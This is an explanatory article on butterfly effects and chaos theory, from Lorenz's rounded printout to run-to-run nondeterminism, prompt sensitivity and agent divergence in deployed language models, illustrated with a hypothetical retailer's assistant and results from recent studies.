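# Butterfly effects and unintended consequences in deployed AI systems

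## What is a butterfly effect, and when does an AI system have one?

A butterfly effect is a large difference in outcome that results from a very small difference at the start. The term comes from meteorology, where a tiny error in measuring the air can grow until a forecast for a few weeks ahead is worthless. Mathematicians call this behaviour chaos. People now also use the term for deployed AI systems, meaning those that a company or public body has put into service with real users. For example, a customer rewords a question slightly and gets the opposite answer, or a developer edits one line of instructions and complaints go up. Some of these cases work the way the weather does, but many do not, and a remedy for one kind can be useless against another.

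### Rounded numbers and a question about a butterfly

Around 1960 Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was running a simplified weather simulation with twelve variables on an early computer. *Chaos at fifty* (Motter and Campbell, 2013) reprints his account. He wanted a closer look at one stretch of simulated weather, so he stopped the machine, typed in a line of numbers from an earlier printout and restarted it. The new figures matched the old ones at first. Then they differed in the last decimal place, then in the one before it, and the differences kept doubling about every four days until the two runs bore no resemblance to each other, sometime in the second month of simulated weather.

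The printout caused the discrepancy because it rounded numbers to three decimals, while the machine calculated with more. Science News' *Born half a century ago, chaos theory languished for years* gives the example of 0.506127 rounded to 0.506. If that difference of 0.000127 doubles every four days, it reaches 0.52, about as large as the number itself, after 48 days, which fits Lorenz's recollection well.

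The equations were deterministic, so the same starting state always led to the same result. Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, showed why such a system can still be unpredictable. A system that stays within bounds must eventually come very close to a state it has already been in. If small differences died out from there, the system would keep repeating its earlier path. So a bounded system that never settles into repetition must have nearby paths that move apart.

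The butterfly came later, in the subtitle of the talk *Predictability*, where Lorenz (1972) asked whether the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil sets off a tornado in Texas. He wanted to know whether the atmosphere is unstable to perturbations. A perturbation is any small change, deliberate or accidental, to an input, a setting or an internal value. Lorenz added two cautions that popular versions usually omit. If one flap can produce a tornado, so can every other flap by that butterfly and by millions of others, and so can human activities. Also, a flap that can produce a tornado can equally well prevent one. He thought the evidence for instability was overwhelming, but he left the question about the butterfly unanswered.

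### How fast a small difference grows

Take two runs of the same system that start almost alike. The full sequence of states that a run passes through is its trajectory. In a chaotic system the gap between the two trajectories grows, on average and for as long as it is small, by a constant factor per step:

separation(t) = initial separation × e^(λt)

Here t is the number of steps, e is about 2.718, and λ (lambda) is the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which two nearby trajectories separate. The gap doubles every (ln 2)/λ steps if λ is positive and shrinks if λ is negative.

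The prediction horizon, the time for which a forecast stays useful, follows directly. Let the initial separation be the error in measuring the starting state, and let T be the moment when the separation reaches the largest error that the forecaster can tolerate. Then e^(λT) equals the tolerable error divided by the initial error, and taking logarithms of both sides gives

T = (1/λ) × ln(tolerable error / initial error)

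Suppose that errors double every 2 steps, so that λ is (ln 2)/2, or about 0.347. If the initial error is 0.000001 and the tolerable error is 0.1, their ratio is 100,000, whose logarithm is about 11.5. Dividing by λ gives a T of about 33 steps. An instrument a thousand times more precise would add only about 20 steps, because the logarithm of 1,000 is about 6.9. Another thousandfold improvement would add another 20. Lorenz gave a similar example for weather, where errors in the large features double in about three days, so halving the initial errors extends the forecast by three days.

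A chaotic system must stay within bounds as well as amplify small differences. At compound interest, the balance of a savings account and the gap between two such accounts both grow exponentially, but both are easy to predict. In a chaotic system, trajectories separate and fold back among one another within a bounded region. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes chaotic systems as deterministic, nonlinear (effects are not simply proportional to causes), aperiodic (they do not repeat) and sensitive to small differences. The bounds also stop differences from growing exponentially forever. Two weather simulations stop moving apart once they differ as much as any two days picked at random.

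The exponent is also an average, and the actual rate of spread can vary a great deal. Palmer (2024) shows in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* that in Lorenz's later three-variable model, a small ring of starting points spreads at once from some places but does not spread for a while from others. Forecasters therefore run ensembles, typically 50 forecasts from almost identical starting states, and look at how far they scatter. A narrow scatter means the weather is fairly predictable for the moment.

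The simple formula may overestimate how far ahead the real atmosphere can be forecast. It implies that a forecaster can reach any horizon by making the initial error small enough, but errors grow faster at smaller scales and spread from small eddies to clouds to whole weather systems. In Palmer's illustration, a model forecasts seven days ahead, and each halving of its grid spacing adds only half as much time as the previous one. The horizon is then (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) × 7 days, which never exceeds 14 days however fine the grid. *The real butterfly effect* (Palmer, Döring and Seregin, 2014) argues that Lorenz originally used the butterfly to describe this absolute limit. Mathematicians don't yet know whether the equations of fluid flow have such a limit.

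### Most flaps come to nothing, and averages hold

*The butterfly effect* (Haghani, 2025) points out that many systems are not chaotic, and that in those systems a small change usually has a small effect. Moving a chair an inch, for example, leaves the room much as it was. The common belief that every small act has huge consequences is therefore a misreading of the butterfly effect. Even in a chaotic system, it makes little sense to credit one flap with one tornado, since countless other disturbances could be credited equally well.

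A system with unpredictable paths can still be predictable in some respects, and the other misreading is to assume that it can't. Nobody can predict whether it will rain in Oslo on 14 January ten years from now, but anyone can predict that Oslo's January that year will be colder than its July. Rain on a particular day is weather, a single path, while the difference between seasons is climate, an average over many paths. Lorenz made this distinction himself. He proposed that tiny disturbances don't change how often tornadoes occur over the years and at most change their order, and he thought that weekly average temperatures might be predictable further ahead than the weather patterns of particular days.

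The reassurance applies only to disturbances to the state of a system whose rules stay the same. More heat in the atmosphere in effect changes the rules, and then the averages move as well. Similarly, a year of steady error rates tells an operator how an AI system behaved that year, but a new version may have a different rate.

### A language model at work

Most of the AI systems discussed here are language models, which are programs that continue a text. A language model reads and produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its context is all the text available to it when it produces the next token. This consists of the developer's instructions, the user's message, any documents the system has looked up, and the reply so far. The model uses the context to calculate a probability for every token it could produce next. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice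 of token is. At temperature 0 the system always chooses the most likely token, and at higher settings it sometimes chooses less likely ones. The system then adds the chosen token to the context and repeats the calculation.

An early token in a language model's output can influence all the later ones, but it is harder to say whether this makes language models chaotic in the strict sense. An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a search engine or a customer database and reading the results before it takes the next step. This gives early choices more opportunity to influence later ones. For example, what the agent reads at step nine may depend on what it did at step two.

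The numerical examples use one invented system, a retailer's customer-service assistant that is built on a language model and handles 5 million messages a day. It answers questions about deliveries, looks up orders, pays some refunds on its own and passes other cases to human staff.

### Four routes from a small cause to a large outcome

Suppose a bank automatically approves loans for anyone with a credit score of 620 or more. An applicant with 620 gets the loan and one with 619 is refused. The outcomes differ because the rule has a jump at 620, not because a small difference has grown. A threshold makes outcomes extremely sensitive to small changes near it and quite insensitive everywhere else, so an applicant who climbs from 700 to 740 sees no change. Thresholds also occur in nature. Motter and Campbell give the example of a fluid heated from below, in which rolling currents start suddenly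 once the temperature difference passes a certain value. In the retailer's assistant, the threshold might be a rule that pays a refund at once when a fraud score is below 0.30 and otherwise sends the case to a person.

Lorenz found exponential growth in his printouts, and it is the only one of the four routes that amounts to chaos. It takes time to magnify a small difference, whereas a threshold can do so at once. Staying far from a threshold keeps a system safe from that route, but in the chaotic region nearby paths diverge from practically every state. As the horizon formula shows, a given increase in precision postpones the divergence by a fixed number of steps but never prevents it. A tester of such a system would therefore do better to run a long conversation many times and study the spread of results than to try to predict its exact wording.

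In a feedback loop, a system's outputs influence its later inputs. Suppose the retailer's help page has two equally good articles about returns and puts the one with more clicks on top. On the first morning, three of the first four visitors happen to open article A. Article A goes to the top, where people tend to click, and article B never catches up. This is path dependence, the lasting influence of early, possibly random, events on where a process ends. The timing of the small event matters more here than its size, since three extra clicks on B that morning would have reversed the result, while the same clicks a year later would do nothing. The strength of the feedback determines how large such a lead can grow.

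Path dependence also makes long-run averages less informative. A different flap in Lorenz's weather changes the sequence of storms but not the climate, whereas a different first morning on the help page changes the long-run share of clicks. A company that measured that share for a year would get a stable and precise figure, but would be wrong to conclude from it which article customers prefer.

Scale can produce a large effect without amplification. If new wording in the assistant's replies causes one extra request for a human per 500 customer messages, 10,000 more people join the queue every day. If each staff member handles 100 cases per shift, the retailer needs 100 more staff on duty. No single customer would notice anything odd, and a manager reading a few dozen conversations probably wouldn't either. Unlike in the other routes, the effect is strictly proportional to the change, so halving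 the change would also halve the extra queue.

Real cases tend to combine these mechanisms. If an update to the retailer's assistant raised every fraud score by 0.01, most customers would be unaffected because their scores are nowhere near the 0.30 line. But suppose one message in 100 asks for a refund, which makes 50,000 requests a day, and one in 50 of those had a score within 0.01 below the line. Then 1,000 customers a day who used to get their money immediately would have to wait for a person. If the retailer later retrained the fraud score on the cases its staff reviewed, the shift would become part of a feedback loop. Someone looking back might well call this a butterfly effect, although no chaos was involved. Measuring customers' accounts more precisely would not have helped, but a less abrupt rule around 0.30 might have.

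### Damping

Many small differences simply shrink. Damping is the opposite of exponential growth, with a negative λ in the same formula. If a gap halves every 2 steps, a difference of 0.1 falls to 0.000001 in about 33 steps, the earlier calculation run backwards. A marble in a bowl is the usual picture: nudge it and it rolls back to the bottom. The bottom of the bowl is an attractor, a set of states towards which different starting points move. (Chaotic systems can have attractors as well, but there the trajectories approach a common region and go on separating inside it.)

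The same system can shrink differences under some conditions and enlarge them under others. Lorenz's three equations from 1963 include a parameter, ρ, for the strength of the heating. According to the reference article *Lorenz system*, every solution converges to the same state of rest when ρ is below 1, so any initial difference disappears. When ρ is 28 and the other parameters have their well-known values, small differences grow exponentially. Motter and Campbell describe a mixed case, a pendulum with heavy friction and a regular push, which almost always ends up rotating steadily either clockwise or anticlockwise. A small nudge can determine the final direction when the pendulum's state is close to the boundary between these two outcomes, but the nudge's effect dies away when the state is far from that boundary.

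Damping is also why some scientists doubt that the butterfly metaphor is literally true. Pielke, Shen and Zeng (2024), in *Butterfly effects*, argue that a butterfly in Brazil cannot cause a tornado in Texas, because friction between molecules damps out a disturbance as small as a wingbeat before it can spread. Palmer, in *Butterfly effects*, replied that their model is plausible but heuristic and that nobody has rigorously proved or disproved the effect. He pointed to recent work on turbulence which suggests that large circulations may be sensitive even to the motion of single molecules. The dispute does not affect the growth law, since Pielke and his colleagues accept that Lorenz's equations are sensitive to their starting values. They deny only that this particular disturbance lasts long enough to grow.

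An AI system can forecast a chaotic process well without sharing its sensitivity to small changes. Palmer reports a 2023 experiment in which Tobias Selz and George Craig of the German Aerospace Center compared a conventional physics-based weather model with Pangu, a model trained on past weather. They ran pairs of forecasts whose starting states differed by a realistic error, then cut that error to a thousandth of its size. The tiny differences now grew very fast in the physics-based model, as theory predicts, but hardly grew in Pangu. Palmer attributes this to the training data, which never show such growth because real observations at the smallest scales are already about as wrong as they can be. The experiment covers only one AI model from 2023, and later ones may behave differently, but it is a good reason not to assume that a system must have a butterfly effect because it is complicated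 or was trained on complicated data.

In the strict sense, an AI system has a butterfly effect when small differences in its state grow exponentially while its behaviour stays within bounds. In the looser sense, it has one whenever any of the four routes is stronger than the damping, which has to be measured for each system. The retailer's assistant has plenty of damping. A customer who types "refnud" will most likely get the same help as one who types "refund", and customers will usually say so when the assistant misunderstands them.

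### Unintended consequences

An unintended consequence is an outcome that the people who acted were not aiming at. It may be bad or welcome, and they may have foreseen it and gone ahead anyway. The cause can be any size and is often large. Suppose a retailer makes the major decision to close its telephone line and send everyone to its AI assistant. Customers who cannot easily type lose their way of getting help, which nobody wanted. Or suppose the retailer instructs the assistant to keep conversations short to save money. The assistant closes cases before it has solved them, customers write again, and the number of messages goes up.

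Small causes can also have large effects that somebody intended. For example, an engineer might end a nationwide outage by correcting one character in a configuration file. A team that looks only for small causes will miss cases like the closed telephone line, where someone needed to ask beforehand who depended on it.

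## Why can the same input give different outcomes on two runs?

When a customer asks the retailer's assistant the same question twice and gets two different answers, the usual reason is a temperature above 0, which makes runs differ by design. At temperature 0 the same input should produce the same text every time, but in practice it often doesn't. This is partly because of rounding, as in Lorenz's printout, and partly because of how many other people are using the service at the time.

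### Adding the same numbers in a different order

Computers usually do this arithmetic in floating point, a format that keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 again leaves 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8 and then 1,008, which rounds to 1,010, so the total depends on the order of the additions. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, gives a more extreme example. Eight numbers that sum to exactly zero gave 102 different totals when added in 10,000 random orders.

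To produce each token, a language model computes sums of thousands of terms in each of its layers, the successive stages of its calculation. If the order of addition changes, the scores it gives the possible next tokens also change slightly.

### Other customers' messages

Thinking Machines Lab rejects the common explanation that the order changes in language models because the parallel cores of a graphics processor (GPU) finish at different times. In some GPU programs, each core does add its result to a shared total as soon as it finishes, but the programs that calculate the next token normally don't work this way. When the lab ran the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data, every result matched to the last bit.

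The lab's explanation is that a server handles requests in batches, whose size depends on how busy the service is. With a large batch, each core can work out whole sums by itself, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits a sum among several cores and adds up the subtotals. A question that arrives at a quiet moment may therefore get slightly different scores from the same question at a busy one, even though the content of other customers' messages doesn't affect the answer. The server as a whole is deterministic, since the same set of requests would always produce the same outputs, but no customer can see or control the other requests in the set.

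Not everyone has adopted this account. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) still lists nondeterministic GPU programs as a cause of small differences between runs of open-weight models (models anyone can download and run). That may be right for particular installations. *GYROval* (2026) attributes the differences to batching rather than to rounding, but these are two parts of one explanation, because batching changes the order in which numbers are added, and that order affects the result only because computers round.

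### From a rounding error to a different word

At temperature 0, the model picks the token with the highest score. Suppose that batch size affects rounding, which can move each score by up to 0.001. If "delivered" leads "shipped" by 0.5, the model picks "delivered" whatever the batch size. If the lead is only 0.0005, the batch size can change which word the model picks. This is a threshold like the bank's cut-off at 620, where a tiny change in score affects the outcome only if the score is already close to the cut-off.

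*Numerical Instability and Chaos* (Islam, Villarreal and colleagues, 2026) measures how tiny numerical changes affect two open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. A model converts each token into a long list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers changed these numbers in tiny steps and recorded the model's final internal state. More than half of the steps left that state unchanged, because rounding wiped out the difference. A few caused sudden jumps. The paper reports enormous amplification factors for those jumps, mainly because the factors are calculated by dividing by a tiny step. The jumps themselves were small, and in three of the four combinations of model and question set, the top token's lead over the second-ranked token stayed the same to four decimal places.

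The results were different when two tokens were nearly tied. Using the prompt "The capital of France is", Islam and colleagues adjusted the embedding until the two leading tokens had almost equal scores, then tested points within 0.00000001 of it in each direction. The winning token differed between neighbouring points about 16% of the time, with no recognisable pattern. Because they created the tie deliberately, the experiment doesn't show how often near ties occur when a model generates text.

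Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, at temperature 0, and let each answer run to 1,000 tokens. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 of them gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

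Those 8 answers can account for at most 8 of the 80 versions, so at least 72 must have come from later splits among the other 992 answers. Once two texts differ by a token, the model calculates every later token from a different context, and each context has its own near ties. The texts may still convey the same facts.

Suppose the retailer's average reply has 100 tokens, for a total of 500 million tokens a day, and that one token in 100,000 is so nearly tied with another that the batch determines which token is chosen. About 5,000 replies a day would then contain a word that depended on how busy the server was. Most of the differences would be as minor as "on the way" instead of "on its way", but a near tie causes trouble when it affects a decision, such as whether to pay a refund.

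### The fix and what it costs

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the three operations in which the batch affected the order of addition, so that the order stayed the same regardless of load. The hardest was attention, the operation that lets a token draw on earlier ones. In standard software, the number of pieces a long sum is split into depends on how many cores need work. The lab fixed the size of the pieces instead, so a sum over 1,000 earlier tokens is always split into three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With these changes, all 1,000 answers about Feynman came out identical, which is strong evidence for the lab's explanation that the batch's effect on the arithmetic had caused the differences.

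The remedy makes the system slower. In a test with a smaller model on one GPU, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first deterministic version and 42 after an improvement to the attention step. *GYROval* puts the loss at roughly a third of a server's throughput, so the retailer would need about 50% more hardware to answer the same number of messages. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the same remedy to SGLang, another program for running language models. A company that rents a model over the internet generally can't install it, though. According to *GYROval*, hosted services don't currently guarantee identical outputs, and Anthropic's documentation states that results at temperature 0 "will not be fully deterministic".

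Batch-independent arithmetic also removes only one source of small differences, since a different GPU or a new software version may still round differently. The model remains as sensitive to small differences as before, so a customer who adds a comma can still get a different answer.

Rounding differences can do more harm in training than in a single conversation. In reinforcement learning, one program uses the model to generate answers, and another adjusts the model based on the rewards those answers earn. The method assumes that both programs calculate the same probabilities, but they often round differently. When Thinking Machines Lab trained a model on math problems without correcting for this mismatch, the reward collapsed partway through. Training went smoothly when the two programs produced identical numbers, and also when the lab kept the mismatch but added a standard statistical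 correction.

### A quiet stretch and then a jump

Batching makes it hard to study what happens between the first tiny difference and the first different word, because nobody controls the size of the difference. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, therefore introduced differences of a known size. They ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, at temperature 0. They added random changes with a total size of 0.00025 to 0.0005 to the embeddings of a prompt. These changes are smaller than any a user could make by typing, since even one different letter alters the embeddings far more, but they are about as large as a single rounding step in the model's 16-bit numbers.

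In about 90% of the pairs of runs, both runs produced the same tokens at first. They differed only in the model's internal values, and that difference sometimes shrank. Eventually it changed which token the model chose, and the internal states then moved apart rapidly until they were about as far apart as they could get. How long the two runs kept producing the same tokens varied widely from pair to pair.

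For a change in the prompt to affect a token much later, something has to carry it forward, and in this type of model only attention can do that. Jaca and colleagues tested its role by limiting how many recent tokens the model could draw on:

- With a window of one token, each token could draw only on itself, and the runs never diverged.
- With a very small window, the runs diverged almost at once, because the altered tokens made up most of what the model could use.
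- With a medium window, the runs again stayed together. The unaltered part of the context outweighed the change at first, and after a while the altered prompt had slid out of the window and only identical text remained.
- With a large window, the altered prompt stayed within reach, and the runs diverged consistently but late.

So a model's sensitivity does not consistently rise or fall as it gets more context. The results for the medium window also show that a disturbance can vanish completely if it leaves the window before changing a token.

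The same researchers calculated which parts of the model enlarge a small disturbance. Attention does so mainly because the disturbance changes the proportions in which it mixes information from earlier tokens. The mixing alone does not enlarge a disturbance. The feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately, enlarge an average disturbance in all but the first few layers. Normalization, which rescales the internal values to a standard size, counteracts this growth. Together, these effects made a disturbance grow quickly in the first layers, stay level through the middle and shrink in the last ones.

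The paper contradicts itself about residual connections, which add a block's input to its output. Its summary groups them with normalization as stabilizing, but its detailed analysis describes them as the route by which a disturbance survives. The detailed analysis is more convincing, since a connection that copies its input forward also copies any disturbance in it. Jaca and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the component analysis on a second model, Phi-4-mini-instruct, but the 90% figure comes from a single small model.

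### 60,000 attempts at fixing software

In an agent, a different word can lead to a different action. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this effect on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. For each problem, the agent has to repair a program, and automatic tests check the repair. They used three open-weight models and two scaffolds, which are the programs that give a model its tools and pass the results back to it. Each model ran in each scaffold at two temperatures, 0 and the one its developers recommend. Ten runs through all 500 tasks in each of these 12 set-ups produced 60,000 trajectories.

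The best of ten runs solved 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points more of the tasks than the worst, depending on the set-up. A developer who tested a new version once and saw a gain of two or three points could not have distinguished it from chance. To detect a gain of two points, the researchers recommend about nine runs of each version.

Temperature 0 did not help. Here are the results in R2E-Gym, one of the two scaffolds, with the standard deviation between runs:

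| Model | Tasks solved at the recommended temperature | Tasks solved at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

Scores did not vary less at temperature 0 for any of the six pairings of model and scaffold, and DeepSWE-preview performed much worse. An operator who sets the temperature to 0 for consistency may get a weaker agent that is no more consistent.

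The setting did delay the first difference between two runs. For DeepSWE-preview in the simpler scaffold, its median position moved from token 5 to token 56, and for Qwen3-32B from token 9 to token 32. Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that the median split still falls within the first 1% of the trajectory, although elsewhere in their paper they say that every split does.

In one example, Qwen3-32B ran twice at temperature 0 on the same task, which was to change a class called Paginator in Django, a framework for building websites. The first 93 tokens of reasoning were the same in both runs. From token 94, their plans differed: one was to search for the Paginator class, and the other was to check the Django source code. The first run then searched inside a single file, inserted the new code in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place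 and solved the task.

The choice of words at token 94 may not have decided the result, because the runs also differed at many later points. A different choice at any of those points might have let the first run succeed or made the second fail. To measure the effect of token 94, someone would have to restart the agent many times from each of the two wordings and compare the success rates.

Runs that diverge early can still end with the same result. Devstral-2 in the simpler scaffold solved 49.1% of the tasks in all five attempts and 23.8% in none, so the outcome was the same in every run on about 73% of the tasks. There are usually several ways to find a faulty line, and some tasks are too hard for a given agent however it starts.

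This also explains why the total scores vary much less than the trajectories do. Suppose that 100 of the 500 tasks are coin tosses and the other 400 always turn out the same. The number of solved tasks then has a standard deviation of √(100 × ½ × ½) = 5, or 1 percentage point, and the scores of ten runs would typically span about 3 points, which is close to the observed spread. The average is fairly steady, as climate is compared with weather, but the outcome for a person whose case is one of the coin tosses remains unpredictable.

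### Commercial models from 2026

The 60,000-trajectory study included no leading commercial models. The evidence on those models comes mostly from repeated runs that researchers made while studying something else. It compares finished results, so it doesn't show at which token two runs first differ.

*Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at temperature 0 wrote 6 to 11 different versions of the code in each experiment. Every version was correct, and they differed in variable names, comments and arrangement. This pattern is expected when a task has a clear right answer that the model reaches easily.

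*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) repeated a measurement of capacity five times on each of ten commercial models. Nine of them did not let the user control the temperature. The tenth, Claude Sonnet 4.6, ran at temperature 0, yet its five results varied the most. A single measurement could differ by 20 to 30% from the others for the same model. Even so, when two models' capacities differed by more than 10% in the original measurements, their order never changed in the repeats.

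*M-GATE* (2026) notes that some reasoning models don't accept a temperature of 0. It also cites earlier work in which accuracy varied by a few percentage points between runs with the same settings. The variation was largest for reasoning models, whose long chains of intermediate text give an early difference more time to affect the outcome.

### Does this amount to chaos?

Jaca and colleagues argue that language models show the hallmarks of chaos in the strict sense. They cite the divergence of runs, internal states that stay within bounds, diagrams of recurring states that resemble those of Lorenz's system, and signs of fractal structure. However, a resemblance between diagrams is weak evidence, and the study lacks a robust overall estimate of the Lyapunov exponent, the decisive quantity. When the researchers fitted exponential growth to the gap between two runs, the fit was generally poor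 because the gap stayed flat or shrank and then jumped. They concede that the discreteness of tokens prevents a robust overall estimate, and instead count the tokens before the first difference.

*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) summarizes about 200 papers and lists the exponent for text generation as an open problem, since nobody has measured it. A table in the same paper marks the "divergence of nearby generations" as measured. These can both be true because several groups have observed that runs separate, but whether the separation is chaotic depends on how the gap grows, and nobody has established the growth rate.

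Lorenz's argument is also hard to apply to language models because it relied on a system that comes back close to where it has been. A text only gets longer, so, as Farid points out, the system never returns to an earlier state. If only the most recent tokens count as the state, some models do return to earlier states, but by repeating themselves, which is the opposite of chaos. Farid ran GPT-2, a small model from 2019, at temperature 0 on 40 prompts, and in 37 cases it began repeating the same passage within 320 tokens. Each repetition made the next one more likely. At the weakest point of the loop, the repeated token's median lead over the next most likely token rose from 0.36 in the second round to 2.33 in the sixth, which is far too large for a rounding error to overturn.

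Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, measured positive exponents in models of up to 72 billion parameters, but with an unusual setup. Jones fed back a blend of all the tokens' embeddings, weighted by their probabilities, instead of adding one chosen token to the context, and kept the rest of the context fixed. Two blends can differ by an arbitrarily small amount, so a gap between them can grow smoothly, whereas two chosen tokens are either the same or different. The loop either repeated itself or behaved chaotically, depending on the temperature and on a constant offset that Jones added to the model's internal values. Changing only the layout of the batch altered the text of 173 of 192 chaotic loops, but only 7 of 192 repeating ones.

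Jones also derived how much this loop stretches a small difference in one step:

stretching = (1/T) × Σ × J

T is the temperature, J describes how strongly the network's internal output responds to its input, and Σ describes how widely the probabilities are spread over different tokens. Σ and J are matrices, so the stretching depends on the direction of the difference. As T approaches 0, the most likely token takes almost all the probability, Σ shrinks faster than 1/T grows, and small differences die out. The exception is a near tie, where Σ does not shrink and the stretching grows in proportion to 1/T. The loop's sensitivity therefore becomes confined to near ties as T falls, which fits the quiet stretches and sudden jumps in ordinary text. But Jones says that ordinary generation, with its growing context, is a different system, so the exponents do not carry over to it.

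The measurements so far fit a series of thresholds better than chaos, which remains a hypothesis about ordinary text generation. Either way, a difference as small as a rounding error can change a word, the change may come long after the difference arises, and an agent can end up with the opposite result.

The label does affect what to expect from more precise arithmetic. If small differences grew exponentially, the horizon formula would apply, and a thousandfold gain in precision would only postpone the split by a fixed number of tokens. If near ties alone cause the splits, the same gain would make a decisive tie about a thousand times rarer, and the retailer's 5,000 affected replies a day would fall to about 5. This second estimate assumes that rounding errors don't build up from one token to the next. Attention can carry and enlarge a hidden disturbance, so the actual benefit may fall between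 the two estimates. Researchers could test this by running the same prompts at several levels of precision and recording where the runs split.

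## How much do wording and context change the answer?

Customers usually word the same question differently. One asks "Can I still return these shoes?" and another asks "Is it too late to send these shoes back?", and both should get the same answer. When a question has a definite answer, rewording it now has little effect on a strong model's average score, though it can still change individual answers. Rewording has more effect on opinions, creative writing and the choice of sources.

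### Spaces, greetings and separators

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the layout of the prompt, which is the text a model receives. They varied the capitalization, the spacing, and the mark between a label such as "Passage" and the text after it. They tried ten random layouts for each of 53 classification tasks, with one or five solved examples in each prompt (few-shot prompting). The median gap in accuracy between a task's best and worst layouts was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. Layout could also change which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points in one layout, the other led by at least two points in another layout about 14% of the time.

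Salinas and Morstatter (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts*, tested changes closer to what users type, such as a greeting or a "Thank you". They gave GPT-3.5 and three sizes of Llama 2 eleven classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive, with 24 variations of the prompt, all at temperature 0. Adding a single space at the start or end of the prompt changed more than 500 of GPT-3.5's 11,000 answers. Asking for a particular output format changed at least 10% of those answers, and accuracy was 78.6% with a Python list but 74.4% with XML. Llama 2 7B, the smallest model, was the most erratic. It scored 41.8% on the standard prompt, 52.6% with a $10 tip offered and 35.3% with a tip ruled out, while GPT-3.5's accuracy varied by only 0.3 points across the tipping variants.

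Some of the changes in GPT-3.5's 500 changed answers may have come from ordinary variation between runs, which can occur even at temperature 0. Newer models have since replaced every model in both studies, so the figures describe the systems of 2023.

### When the scoring rule creates the difference

Suppose a test asks when a parcel arrived, and the scoring program accepts only replies that begin with "3 March". The model gets the point if it answers the prompt "Give the date" with "3 March", but gets nothing if it answers "Could you tell me when it arrived?" with "It arrived on 3 March". Over 100 such questions, this change in wording would lower accuracy from 100% to 0% even though every reply was correct. Other scoring programs ignore the reply and compare the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token. If a new wording leads the model to begin with "The answer is", all four probabilities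 are tiny and their order means little.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from scoring of this kind. They ran seven models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) with 12 prompt templates each. They scored the answers both by conventional rules and with a judge, a second language model that decides whether a reply means the same as the correct answer. On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's accuracy under the conventional rules ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template. The standard deviation was 28 points under those rules and half a point with the judge. Using the judge also made the ranking of four open-weight models more consistent, raising the average correlation between templates from 0.30 to 0.92. Conventional rules worked about as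 well as the judge on the MATH benchmark, where they already recognized different ways of writing the same expression.

These results cast doubt on the size of the 2023 spreads, because Sclar and colleagues compared the probabilities of the permitted answers. They found even larger spreads when they required an exact match. This doubt applies less to Salinas and Morstatter, who also designed their program to read badly formatted answers.

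But a judge also has a prompt, and *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that rewording it can change the judge's verdicts and sometimes reverse the ranking of the models it assesses, and that combining several wordings helps considerably. In a very small test in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini preferred the same reply under two equivalent instructions on only seven of ten questions. Wording may not explain all of that disagreement, because a judge's verdicts also vary when its instructions stay the same, as *JudgeSense* (2026) points out. The judge in *Flaw or Artifact?* had an easier task than choosing between two replies, because it could compare each answer with the correct one. Human annotators largely agreed with its verdicts.

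Some sensitivity remained under better scoring. The same annotators checked 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. Correctness was the same under every template for 73% of the questions, but for only 52% of those from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Hua and colleagues take this as evidence of stability, but about one question in four was answered correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others. On ARC-Challenge this happened to 14% of the sampled questions, although Gemma-2's overall accuracy barely changed.

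### What a steady average hides

A change in accuracy shows only the net gain or loss in correct answers. If a new wording corrects seven answers on a 100-question test and makes six others wrong, accuracy rises by one percentage point, although 13 answers have changed.

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how rewording questions changed both average accuracy and the grades on individual questions for 13 models, the strongest of which was GPT-4.1. The researchers generated several rewordings of each question and discarded those that failed automatic checks of meaning. People who checked a sample agreed that 92 to 98% of the rewordings asked exactly the same thing as the original. Average accuracy typically moved by 0 to 5 points. But for up to 23% of the questions, the answer to the original wording received a different grade from the most common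 answer across its rewordings.

The table shows approximate results for GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The figures are scaled to 100 questions and rest on the assumption that every changed grade switched between right and wrong.

| | Right after rewording | Wrong after rewording | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on the original wording | 75 | 6 | 81 |
| Wrong on the original wording | 7 | 12 | 19 |
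| Total | 82 | 18 | 100 |

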